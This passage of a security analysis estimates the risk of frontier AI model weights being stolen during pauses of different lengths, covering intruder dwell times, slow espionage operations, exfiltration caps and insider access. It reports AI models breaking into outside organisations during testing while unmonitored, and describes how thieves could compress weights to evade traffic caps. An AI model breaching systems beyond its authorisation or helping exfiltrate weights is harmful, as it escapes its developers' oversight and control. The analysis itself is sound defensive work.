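When a developer does not know its own monthly risk, using a single average rate overstates the danger of a long pause. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5% a month, the chance of theft over 36 months is 50%, not the 63% that the average rate of 2.75% implies. The longer the weights go without being stolen, the more likely it is that the true rate is the lower one, so the expected monthly risk falls even though the true rate stays constant.

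If 500 developers have good security and a monthly theft risk of 0.5%, and another 500 have poor security and a monthly risk of 5%, then after three years about 417 of the well-defended developers and 79 of the poorly defended ones will still have their weights safe. The average monthly risk among those whose weights are still safe will have fallen from 2.75% to 1.2%, because most of the poorly defended developers will already have had their weights stolen.

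No developer in this example has improved its security, and the 79 poorly defended ones still face a 5% risk every month. A developer that goes three years without a theft has good reason to think it is probably well defended, because the chance that it is poorly defended has fallen from 50% to 16%. Those three years gave it evidence about its security without improving it. If it responds by cutting its security budget, its monthly risk may rise from 0.5% to 5%.

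The reasoning also assumes that the developer would notice a theft. A developer that would never find out learns nothing from three years without a detected theft. As far as it can tell, it is still equally likely to have good or poor security, and there is a 50% chance that somebody already has its weights.

If attackers work in stages, a developer can learn little from the absence of theft early in a pause. In the three-stage example, there is a 98.6% chance of no theft in the first three months, even though theft within three years is almost certain. A government deciding whether to extend a three-month pause should therefore give little weight to the fact that nobody has stolen the weights so far.

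### Better tools for attackers and defenders

All the examples so far assume that an attacker in the third year has the same tools as one in the first. AI models that find and use software flaws make this doubtful. Lindner pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI can keep probing a weak spot when a person might get tired, and that it lets people with modest technical skills carry out attacks they couldn't before.

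Several events in 2026 showed what such models could do. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three different models had broken into three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. It said the models were running without the monitoring and filters that it uses for public versions. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during an evaluation. In June, a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach the system and use the flaw without being stopped.

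The closest of these events to an attack on a frontier developer came in October, when Cathedral, an outside group of researchers, used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they got in through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that they reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said they had not reached source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

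AI can cut the first stage of an attack to hours, at least against business systems, though the weights remain out of reach. In the three-stage example, removing the first stage raises the three-month risk from 1.4% to 9%. If better tools instead halved the length of all three stages, the three-month risk would be 8%. The three-year risk was already 94%, so faster attacks can add only a few percentage points. Under a staged model, then, AI most weakens the argument that brief pauses are safe.

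Defenders have the same kind of tools. Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Each fix may remove a flaw that an attacker was keeping in reserve, so the long lifetimes of flaws that Ablon and Bogart found could become much shorter. But a fix protects a machine only after somebody installs it, and McQueen and colleagues noted in 2005 that administrators took a long time to do so. Defenders gain most when they get a new model before attackers do, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to 40 firms first.

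Whether defenders keep that head start depends on who is pausing. In a coordinated freeze, no participant trains or releases a stronger model, so attackers' tools improve more slowly. Defenders can use existing models to search their software for flaws, and those models can find only a limited number. If defenders fix flaws faster than new code adds them, the hazard rate falls. But attackers can still learn to use existing models better, and developers outside the agreement may continue to build stronger ones.

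In a unilateral pause, other companies keep releasing stronger models, which attackers can use against the paused developer. The developer can buy access to these models for its own defence, but it may get them no earlier than the attackers do. It also has no new model of its own to test its systems with first. Its position is even worse if it stops using its strongest existing models as well as training new ones. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 included running its most capable models with tools, which is necessary for using them to search for security flaws.

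Nobody has measured how fast any of this changes the risk of weight theft. The next table shows how much it could matter whether the risk rises or falls, starting from an illustrative monthly risk of 1%.

| Hazard rate | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.2% | 16% | 70% |
| Stays the same | 3.0% | 11% | 30% |
| Halves every year | 2.7% | 8% | 14% |

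Over three months, the risk of theft differs by only half a percentage point between the best and worst cases, so a developer planning a brief pause can mostly ignore the trend and concentrate on how secure it is on the first day. Over three years, the risk in the worst case is five times that in the best. A developer can't tell from a good first year which case it is in, because defences that held that year may fail against later tools.

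## Intruders who stay undetected for months or years

An intruder who goes unnoticed in a developer's network can use each extra month of a pause to get closer to the weights. Security firms measure dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's first entry into a network and their detection. It doesn't include the time an attacker spends finding a way in, and it doesn't measure how long the attacker needs to reach the machines that store the weights or to copy terabytes of data out of them. A theft succeeds if the intruder does both before the defender steps in.

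These times can differ greatly, partly because different people may do the work. Some criminals only break in, then hand their access to a second group, which spends almost no time getting in. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of the year's investigations by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, put the median time between break-in and hand-over at more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025.

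### How long intruders last

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before but far below the 416 days of 2011. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

The overall median is low partly because some attackers reveal themselves. In 14% of cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker, usually through a ransom note, after a median of seven days. The median was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider, such as the police or a security firm, told them. Because spies don't send ransom notes, the espionage figure is the better starting point for estimating how long an intruder could stay undetected during a pause.

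Medians also hide the longest stays, which matter most over several years. Mandiant's distribution for all 2025 cases shows how many there were:

| Dwell time | Share of cases | Share lasting longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 41.5% | 58% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 38% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 12% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | |

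The rate of detection falls sharply over time. Victims learned of 62% of intruders within the first month, then roughly 21% of the remaining intruders each month until the sixth month, and only about 10% a month in the second half of the year. An intruder who had lasted six months had about an even chance of lasting a full year. Detection probably slows because careless intruders get caught early and skilled ones remain. In total, 6% of intruders lasted a year. With a median detection time of 14 days, practically none would have lasted that long if they had all faced the same constant chance of detection.

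The long stays have become rarer. In 2018, 19% of Mandiant's cases had lasted more than a year.

### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

The best-documented recent example of long stays involves BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described break-ins by suspected China-linked groups at US law firms, technology companies and other businesses, which Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average, largely because they hid on network appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software.

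In several cases, the intruders used genuine logins to enter a company's internal repositories and download source code. This is closer to weight theft than most espionage is, because source code, like weights, is a technical asset that companies try to keep secret. But code takes up far less space than weights, so these cases don't show that the same intruders could have moved terabytes unnoticed.

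Detection did not always remove the intruders. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a copy of the BRICKSTORM malware with a timer that kept it silent until a set date months later. Dwell time is measured only up to detection, so it can understate how long an intruder keeps some access.

When an intrusion lasts this long, much of the evidence is also deleted before anyone discovers the intrusion. Computers keep logs of logins, file access and network connections, but storing them is expensive, and Mandiant reported that many organisations keep them for only 90 days. If an intrusion is discovered after 393 days, those logs are missing the first 303. Even 360 days of logs would miss the first 33 days, including the entry itself. More detailed records of activity on individual machines are often kept for just 7 to 30 days.

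Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the BRICKSTORM intruders had got in, because the records no longer existed. Without those records, an owner cannot be sure that the route is closed or tell what the intruder copied in the missing months. A developer that found an intruder 14 months into a hold, and had only 90 days of logs, could not tell from them whether the weights were copied in the third month. Kutscher recommended keeping logs well beyond 90 days in central storage. A developer planning a three-year hold would need to keep logs from some time before the hold until its end, where intruders could not delete them.

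BRICKSTORM is one of several campaigns with long intrusions. Mandiant described four recent campaigns by suspected state groups, each of which included some intrusions that lasted several years. One of the four targeted telephone networks, and another, probably Iranian, targeted aerospace and defence firms.

### Three long state intrusions

In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attributed to the Chinese state. They reported that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. It probably copied one victim's central database of accounts and scrambled passwords three times within four years. An intruder who can unscramble the passwords controls every account on the network,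 and a fresh copy keeps the stolen logins up to date. In another confirmed case the group reached one industrial control system and could have reached a second.

Otherwise the group did very little in these networks. The agencies concluded that it was securing positions for sabotage in a future conflict, not gathering intelligence. It did take some data, though. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reported that it was inside a small power and water company from February to November 2023, when the FBI called the company. Investigators found that the intruders had been seeking operating procedures and the layout of the electricity grid. China denies any involvement.

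An even longer stay came to light in June 2026. The security firm Sygnia found that Velvet Ant, another group linked to China, had kept access to a large organisation's isolated network since 2016, according to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026). The intruders had replaced parts of the login software with their own versions and captured what people typed. This shows that intruders can stay in an isolated network for ten years without anyone noticing. RAND's highest security level also relies on an isolated network, along with many other measures, but the case doesn't show that RAND's design would fail, because organisations use the word "isolated" for quite different arrangements.

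The attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software monitors other organisations' networks, has the most useful dates because they show both when the intruders entered and when they succeeded. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The company initially traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* reported that the intruders tested whether they could alter its software in October 2019 and inserted malicious code into real releases from 20 February 2020.

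Nearly 18,000 customers received the altered software, and the intruders used it to spy on a smaller number of them, including US government agencies. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, but the company did not learn of the attack until 12 December, after the security firm FireEye had detected an intruder in its own systems.

In May 2021 SolarWinds' chief executive said that the intruders had been in the network as early as January 2019, according to The Independent's *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (2021). This raised the known dwell time from about 15 months to about 23. The company found the earlier date partly by luck. Its investigators assessed hundreds of terabytes of data and "stumbled across" some old code configurations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*.

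On the revised dates, the intruders ran a test about nine months after first getting in, and put malicious code into real releases after 13 months. A defender who found them at any point in the first year could have stopped the main attack. Weight theft may take more or less time, since a thief has to copy a large file but doesn't have to secretly alter a product.

### How far the figures apply to frontier developers

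All these figures come from intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate how long intruders can last. A five-year stay that began in 2023 cannot appear in the statistics until 2028, and one that nobody discovers will never appear. US officials said that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims was probably too low. In September 2025 Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. Investigators can also date an entry only from the evidence that survives, as at SolarWinds, so lost evidence makes a stay look shorter.

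Mandiant's clients are also not frontier AI developers. Technology companies made up 17% of its 2025 cases, followed by finance at 14.6%, business and professional services at 13.3% and healthcare at 11.9%. A developer with strong security should watch its weight servers much more closely than a hospital watches its office computers, so it would catch intruders sooner. But the developer attracts more skilled attackers, who stay undetected longer. Nobody has published data on how long intruders go undetected at AI developers, so we don't know which effect is larger.

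Finally, dwell time measures how long an intruder could keep trying, but it is weak evidence that they reached what the victim guarded most closely. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its cases, and in many of those the attackers took logins and network information to help them go further. Some of the other 60% may also have involved thefts whose traces had disappeared. The outside researchers who got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 did not reach its weights.

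### Holds of one month, one year and three years

For a hold, the important question is whether an intruder reaches the weights before the defender finds the intruder. Suppose that an intruder is already in the network on the first day and would need six months on average to reach the weights. Suppose also that detection happens at a constant rate and ends the intruder's access. If a is the rate at which the intruder gets to the weights and d is the rate of detection, the chance that the intruder reaches them within a hold of length T is

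a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T))

The first part is the chance that the intruder wins if the race runs to the end, and the second is the chance that the race is over by time T. The table uses two detection rates, one matching the espionage median of 122 days and the other matching the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days. The six-month figure is invented, so the results are illustrations.

| Length of hold | Still undetected at the end (espionage rate) | Has reached the weights (espionage rate) | Still undetected at the end (BRICKSTORM rate) | Has reached the weights (BRICKSTORM rate) |
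|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 14% | 93% | 15% |
| 1 year | 13% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 49% | 6% | 68% |

At these rates, detection makes almost no difference in a one-month pause, because the pause usually ends before the defender notices an intruder. The developer therefore depends on the intruder still being far from reaching the weights.

After a year, this intruder has nearly always either reached the weights or been caught, so extending the pause from one year to three adds very little risk from them. The extra risk comes from new intruders. If one more intruder of the espionage type gets in each year on average, the chance that at least one of them reaches the weights is 14% after a month, 64% after a year and 87% after three years.

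Faster detection therefore helps a long hold more than a short one. If the defender found intruders after two weeks on average, the first intruder's chance of reaching the weights would fall from 14% to 6% in a one-month hold, and from 49% to 7% in a three-year hold.

The BRICKSTORM columns may be the better guide to an intruder who is present on the first day. Long stays are rare but make up much of the total time that intruders spend in networks, so an intruder present on a given day is more likely to be a long-stayer than intruders are overall. As a rough estimate from Mandiant's distribution, 100 intrusions add up to about 9,500 undetected days. This assumes that stays of one to five years last two years on average, stays of five years or more last exactly five, and shorter stays fall in the middle of their bands. Only six of the 100 intrusions last more than a year, but they account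 for nearly half of those days.

A developer that searches its network at the start of a pause should expect any intruders to be unusually good at hiding, because routine alerts will probably have missed them already. Mandiant recommended regularly searching for intruders by comparing network activity with its normal pattern, instead of waiting for an alarm.

### How long copying takes

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. A developer can slow this by capping how much data can leave the servers. The minimum copying time is then the size of the weights divided by the rate at which the intruder can send data out unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes.

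Suppose an intruder can hide 10 gigabytes a day among the permitted traffic. Copying this model then takes 360 days. After a one-month hold, the intruder has about 8% of the file, so the cap protects the weights if, as Brown and colleagues assumed, part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Under the same cap, an intruder who starts on the first day of a one-year hold has the whole file five days before it ends. In a three-year hold, that intruder finishes with about two years left.

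To outlast a hold, a cap must keep the hidden traffic below the size of the weights divided by the length of the hold:

| Length of hold | Hidden traffic must stay below | If the thief makes the file ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 120 GB a day | 12 GB a day |
| 1 year | 9.9 GB a day | 1 GB a day |
| 3 years | 3.3 GB a day | 0.33 GB a day |

The tenfold reduction is illustrative, but Brown and colleagues found that compression is a serious threat to such caps. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, and that goal limits how small the models can get. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair most of the damage afterwards with some extra training. The researchers estimated that such compression could cut the copying time from months to days. Their full tests used small models with public weights, so the size of the effect on frontier models is uncertain,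 though they found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

Faster copying also leaves the defender less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, an intruder has a 70% chance of copying unnoticed for 360 days and a 96% chance of copying unnoticed for 36 days. They kept the daily chance fixed however much data the intruder sent, but acknowledged that heavier traffic might be easier to detect. If it is, a long hold also helps the thief because someone with three years available can copy more slowly and attract less attention.

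Holding a model back from release makes a tight cap much more practical. In the paper's example, a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text sends out about 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model itself. A thief could hide stolen data in a flow that large. A withheld model has no customers. If 1,000 employees each received ten pages a day, the total would be 30 megabytes, and copying the weights would take more than 300 years even if all of that output were stolen data. Employees who run AI agents will need far more output. At a thousand times as much, copying would take 120 days, so the cap would prevent a full copy during a one-month hold but not during a one-year hold.

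The owner can also try to disrupt slow copying by rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this scheme and found that a thief could easily undo it for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model appeared to be much harder. They preferred watermarks, which help an owner identify a stolen copy but do not slow the copying.

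A cap also has to work on every day of the hold. At an ordinary network speed of one gigabit per second, 3.6 terabytes can be copied out in eight hours, so an intruder who already has access to the weights needs only one night when the cap is off. Controls on outbound traffic sometimes fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, and a longer hold leaves more time for a failure. The cap also doesn't stop an employee who can copy the weights to a drive from carrying it out of the building.

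## Spying operations that need years to prepare

An employee who could carry the weights out on a drive may have been working for a foreign intelligence service since before the developer hired them. It takes a long time to get someone into that position, or to plant a flaw in software that the developer will later install. An operation's lead time is the time it needs between its start and its first real chance of success.

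A longer pause could increase the risk of theft by making new kinds of attack worthwhile, as well as by allowing more time for existing ones. Some ways of stealing weights take years to prepare. A state will pay for one of them only if it expects the weights to still be there, and still be worth having, when the preparations are complete. A developer gives the state that assurance if it publicly announces a pause of several years and keeps its best model throughout.

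In the earlier three-stage example, the risk also grew with time, but the attacker started on the first day regardless of the pause's length. Here the attacker first decides whether to start, and that decision depends on how long the pause will probably last.

### A monthly risk that steps up

Suppose that attackers who need little preparation create a theft risk of 0.5% a month. Slower operations begin when the developer announces the pause, and add another 1% a month once 18 months have passed. For a pause of T months, where T is at least 18, the chance of theft is

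1 − 0.995^18 × 0.985^(T − 18)

The table compares this with two other cases, one with no slow operations and one in which they were ready before the pause began. All the rates are illustrative.

| Length of pause | No slow operations | Slow operations from month 18 | Slow operations ready on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 5.8% | 17% |
| 18 months | 8.6% | 8.6% | 24% |
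| 24 months | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| 36 months | 16.5% | 30% | 42% |
| 60 months | 26% | 52% | 60% |

With the step, the three-year risk rises from 16.5% to about 30%. Extending the pause from 12 months to 18 adds about three percentage points, while extending it from 18 to 24 adds about eight. Even a developer that knew its first-year risk exactly would underestimate the three-year risk by almost half if it assumed that the annual risk would stay the same.

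The extra 1% a month amounts to about a one in six chance that a slow operation succeeds in the second half of a three-year pause. No data supports the 1% figure. The sharp step is also a simplification, because operations have different lead times, so the real rate would climb gradually.

### How long slow operations have taken

Past operations give some idea of the possible lead times. The table includes SolarWinds for comparison, and its lead time ends on the date the first infected update reached customers.

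| Operation | Start | First payoff | Discovery | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils backdoor | October 2021 | February 2024 | March 2024 | 28 months |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | March 2020 | December 2020 | At least 14 months |
| Listening device in Moscow | Before August 1945 | 1945 or 1946 | 1952 | Unknown |
| Kim Philby, Soviet agent in British intelligence | 1934 | 1940 | Suspected in 1951, fled in 1963 | About 6 years |

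XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained the program as an unpaid hobby, had little time for it and was struggling with his mental health. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

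The attacker waited another 14 months before hiding a backdoor among the program's test files. On some Linux systems, it let the attacker run any command through the remote-login software without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer, reported the backdoor 33 days after the first infected release, when it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems.

A routine change nearly defeated the attack. In January 2024, developers of a connected program began discussing changes that would have cut the link the backdoor depended on, and they adopted the decisive one in March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that this made the attacker hurry. Slow operations are vulnerable to such changes because their planners must guess what the target will look like years later. An AI developer that keeps the same machines and software throughout a long pause is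 easier to plan for.

The case is good evidence that somebody will spend more than two years on one route into other people's computers. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because the attacker sought access to a very large number of machines rather than one company's secrets, and the backdoor needed commands from outside, which could not reach a server on a properly isolated network.

The listening device in Moscow shows how little effort waiting can take once the preparation is over. On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, according to the NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum note from the US signals intelligence agency. It hung in the office at his residence until 1952. The microphone inside had no battery or wires. It worked only when Soviet agents outside beamed radio waves at it, and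 was almost impossible to detect the rest of the time. The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* describes its working life as potentially limitless.

A thorough search of the residence finally found the listening device. The US government kept the discovery secret until May 1960, when it revealed the device to answer Soviet complaints about American spy flights. Someone using public sources in 1955 to count Soviet listening devices would have missed this one, and today's public record of spying operations that take years to prepare may have similar gaps for AI companies.

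The device picked up speech, which is tiny in data terms compared with a model. Many experts think an attacker could not extract a full set of weights from stray sounds or radio signals, because so little data gets out that way. But RAND pointed out that such signals could reveal the key that decrypts the weights, so a hidden device could help somebody else complete a theft.

### Agents who arrive through the front door

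A state can also train people before they apply for a job and help them become strong candidates, which RAND calls candidate placement. It costs much more than recruiting whoever is available, but is much more likely to produce reliable and extensive access.

One of RAND's examples is Kim Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited in 1934, when he had no secrets to pass on. He joined Britain's foreign intelligence service six years later, came under suspicion in 1951 and fled to the Soviet Union in 1963. His recruiters could not have known which job he would get, so they recruited him before choosing a target. RAND expects states that place agents on a large scale to do the same. Because many employers look for similar qualities, a state that becomes interested in a particular company can send someone it trained long before.

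An agent at an AI company would also have to join the small group of people with access to the weights, which could add years. Philby and most other famous placed agents worked inside governments, where they could do great damage by passing on documents and conversations. RAND's one example from a company is a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. These cases show that some states will wait many years for a well-placed person, but they provide little evidence about whether that person could steal a frontier model's weights.

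Some false employees can be placed without years of preparation. North Korea has IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, often working remotely. Among the 2025 intrusions where Mandiant could identify the way in, malicious insiders were behind 6%, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. Along with long-running espionage, they were a main reason the median dwell time rose that year.

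These workers can get in as quickly as a company can hire them, so even a pause of a few months is long enough for some of them. But Mandiant's figures cover companies of every kind, and an ordinary IT job does not come with access to model weights. A developer that lets people work with the weights only in a guarded building excludes anyone who has to work remotely from another country. To get someone into that building, a state has to find a person who can pass an interview face to face, which makes the lead time long again.

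### Preparations that began before the pause

The argument is weakest in assuming that a state waits for a pause before it starts preparing, because intelligence services build up access long before they know what they will use it for. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of "implants", both physical and digital. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades. Volt Typhoon kept its access to American infrastructure for years while taking very little.

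An agent placed inside an AI developer can also help steal whatever model the company has at the time, and the company will probably still exist in three years whether or not it pauses. A state that takes AI seriously therefore has good reason to have started placing agents already.

If an attacker's preparations are complete on the first day of the pause, the last column of the first table applies. A three-month pause then carries a 4.4% risk instead of 1.5%, and a three-year pause carries 42% instead of 30%. The three-year risk is about nine times the three-month risk, compared with about 20 times when the slow operations start with the pause. Standing access therefore weakens the claim that a long pause allows new kinds of attack, but it raises the risk for both pauses.

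General access is rarely enough, however. In the Stuxnet operation to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, the attackers set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic with a USB drive into the plant, according to press reports that RAND cites. A state with agents and software flaws in reserve would probably still have to find out where a developer keeps the weights, who can reach them and which suppliers the developer uses. A hold makes this tailored work more worthwhile because the model to steal stays the same and may also stay in the same place. The step would most likely come earlier than month 18 but not disappear. If it came at month six, the risk would be 11% after one year and 38% after three.

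### A pause that may end at any time

A state also has to bet that the pause will last. Few pauses have a guaranteed length, and a developer might release or replace the model before a slow operation is ready. Whether this deters a state depends on how likely it thinks the pause is to end early.

Suppose an operation needs 18 months and costs $10 million, the maximum budget in RAND's definition of an OC4 operation. Suppose also that it has a one in ten chance of success if the pause lasts long enough, and that the weights are worth $300 million to the state, in line with Sella Nevo's estimate in the 80,000 Hours interview.

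| What the state expects | Chance that the pause lasts 18 months | Expected gain before costs |
|---|---|---|
| A certain three-year pause | 100% | $30 million |
| A 5% chance each month that it ends | 40% | $12 million |
| A 10% chance each month that it ends | 15% | $4.5 million |

The operation is worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third. An open-ended pause therefore discourages slow operations only if attackers think it will probably be short. A developer could try to create that impression by announcing the pause six months at a time, but after several renewals nobody would expect the next one to be the last. Being vague about the length also causes problems in a coordinated pause, because each participant wants to know how long the others will stay bound.

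The calculation probably makes slow operations look less attractive than they are. It treats the weights as worthless once the pause ends, but they may still be worth stealing, because a developer that starts selling access to the model still keeps the weights secret. A government may also care more about military advantage than about saving money. But if rivals soon build something better, the weights may lose most of their value within 18 months, which favours attackers who can act quickly.

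### Preparing suppliers and staff before the hold

Defences can also take years to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, concentrates on the measures that take longest. Secure buildings, specially protected hardware and a trained security organisation need years of planning. Security features in AI chips also take years to develop, so a developer has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the hardware.

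The task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, and hopes to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. In the stepped example, a developer that could do this would have its full defences a year before the slow operations were ready. A developer that started from nothing on the first day and needed three years would be 18 months too late. Because these defences can take years to build, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advised companies that may eventually need the strongest protection to start planning their buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now.

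How much to spend on slow threats depends on the length of the pause. In the stepped example, halving the risk from either slow operations or fast attacks cuts the total risk over three years from 30% to 24%. Work against fast attacks reduces the total more in a shorter pause, while work against slow operations reduces it more in a five-year pause. However, much of the work against slow operations has to happen before the pause starts.

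Thiergart and colleagues recommended ranking suppliers by how much harm a compromised one could do, inspecting components for tampering, and allowing only tested and signed code on machines that can reach the weights. Before a hold, a developer can also buy the equipment and spare parts it will need, so that a state that starts an operation after the announcement has fewer deliveries to tamper with. Buying early does not help if the equipment had already been tampered with.

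Software is harder to stockpile because it needs security fixes. A developer that waited six weeks before installing any new version would have avoided the XZ backdoor, which was discovered less than five weeks after its release. The same delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, which went unnoticed for more than eight months after the first infected update reached customers. Waiting would also leave known flaws unpatched for six weeks after each fix was released.

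A developer can vet everyone who will work with the weights and then close the list. A state that starts late could no longer send in its own candidate and would have to recruit someone already on the list. Thiergart and colleagues proposed stricter checks for employees with more access, up to interviews with the employee and people who know them. They left open whether a private company can vet people well enough to counter a leading state or needs its government's help. They therefore also wanted two authorised people to approve each critical operation on the weights. That rule matters most if an agent joined the company years before the pause, because that agent could already be on the list when it closes.

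## The number of people who have had access

Authorised staff can steal the weights even if none of them was a foreign agent when the developer stopped giving new people access. An employee who had no thought of theft when the pause began may copy the weights two years later because of debt, a grievance or an offer from abroad. This becomes more likely the more people have access and the longer they keep it.

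### Three ways to count people

The simplest count is the number of people with access today. The number who have ever had access is larger, because it includes everyone who has since left or changed jobs. Person-years of access add up how long each person has had access, so one person with access for a year counts the same as four people with access for three months each.

The table shows how the counts diverge at a hypothetical developer where 1,000 employees have access at any one time. Each year 20% of them leave, and people who have never had access replace them.

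| Length of pause | With access now | Have ever had access | Person-years of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,000 | 1,050 | 250 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 3 years | 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Only someone with access at the time can copy the weights, so the risk of copying grows with person-years of access. The risk that somebody reveals how the company guards the weights or how it trained the model depends more on how many people have ever had access, because people keep that knowledge after they leave.

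All three counts depend on what "access" means. RAND pointed out that most uses of the weights don't require permission to read the whole file, so staff can work through an interface that makes copying difficult. If 1,000 people at a company use a withheld model, only 30 might be able to copy it. Those 30 should include administrators who can change the permissions, even if they never open the file.

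Some copies may also be outside the guarded servers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force that later drafted the SL5 standard, mentioned that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops. She also argued that companies should treat AI models as a new kind of insider. An AI agent running with an employee's permissions can access whatever that employee can, but a count of people with access does not include it.

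### A small yearly chance for each person

Let q be the chance that one person with access steals the weights in one year. If people act independently, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q)^(person-years)

The next table uses a q of 1 in 10,000, which is an illustration.

| People with access | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
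| 200 | 0.5% | 2% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 26% | 39% |

A three-month pause in which 1,000 people have access carries more of this risk than a five-year pause in which 30 people do. The shorter pause adds up to 250 person-years of access, which the smaller group would need more than eight years to reach.

The formula assumes that each person has the same small chance of stealing the weights every year. This is reasonable if theft depends on circumstances, which can change for anyone, but it may depend on character instead. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 people would steal the weights if they could, and would do it within their first year of access. With a fixed staff of 1,000, the risk is then 18% in the first year and zero afterwards, so a longer pause adds no risk. If 1,600 people pass through those 1,000 posts, the total risk rises to 27%. Turnover would then matter for copying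 as well, and a developer would do better to keep its existing staff.

### Evidence from American spies

Research on espionage offers some evidence about the size of q and the role of circumstances. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, in that period. The study was for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre for personnel security research, and drew mainly on press reports, biographies and published case histories. It divided the offenders into 68 who began before 1980, 74 who began in the 1980s and 67 who began in 1990 or later.

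Of the 67 most recent offenders, 37 held a security clearance when they started, or about 1.4 new cases a year. If three million people held clearances at any one time (an illustrative figure), q would be about 1 in 2 million. At that rate, 1,000 people with access for three years would carry a risk of only 0.15%.

That is probably too low for people who can copy a frontier model. Herbig was sure that more spies exist than the public record shows. The US government also investigates people more thoroughly before clearing them than most companies can, and few cleared people handle anything worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On the other hand, most of these spies passed on documents or spoken information, which is far easier than removing terabytes of data, and 28% of the recent group still failed to pass on anything before the authorities caught them.

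A developer can't settle the question from its own experience. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 person-years without a theft to rule out a q above 1 in 10,000. It would take 30 years to accumulate that many if 1,000 people had access, and 1,000 years if only 30 did.

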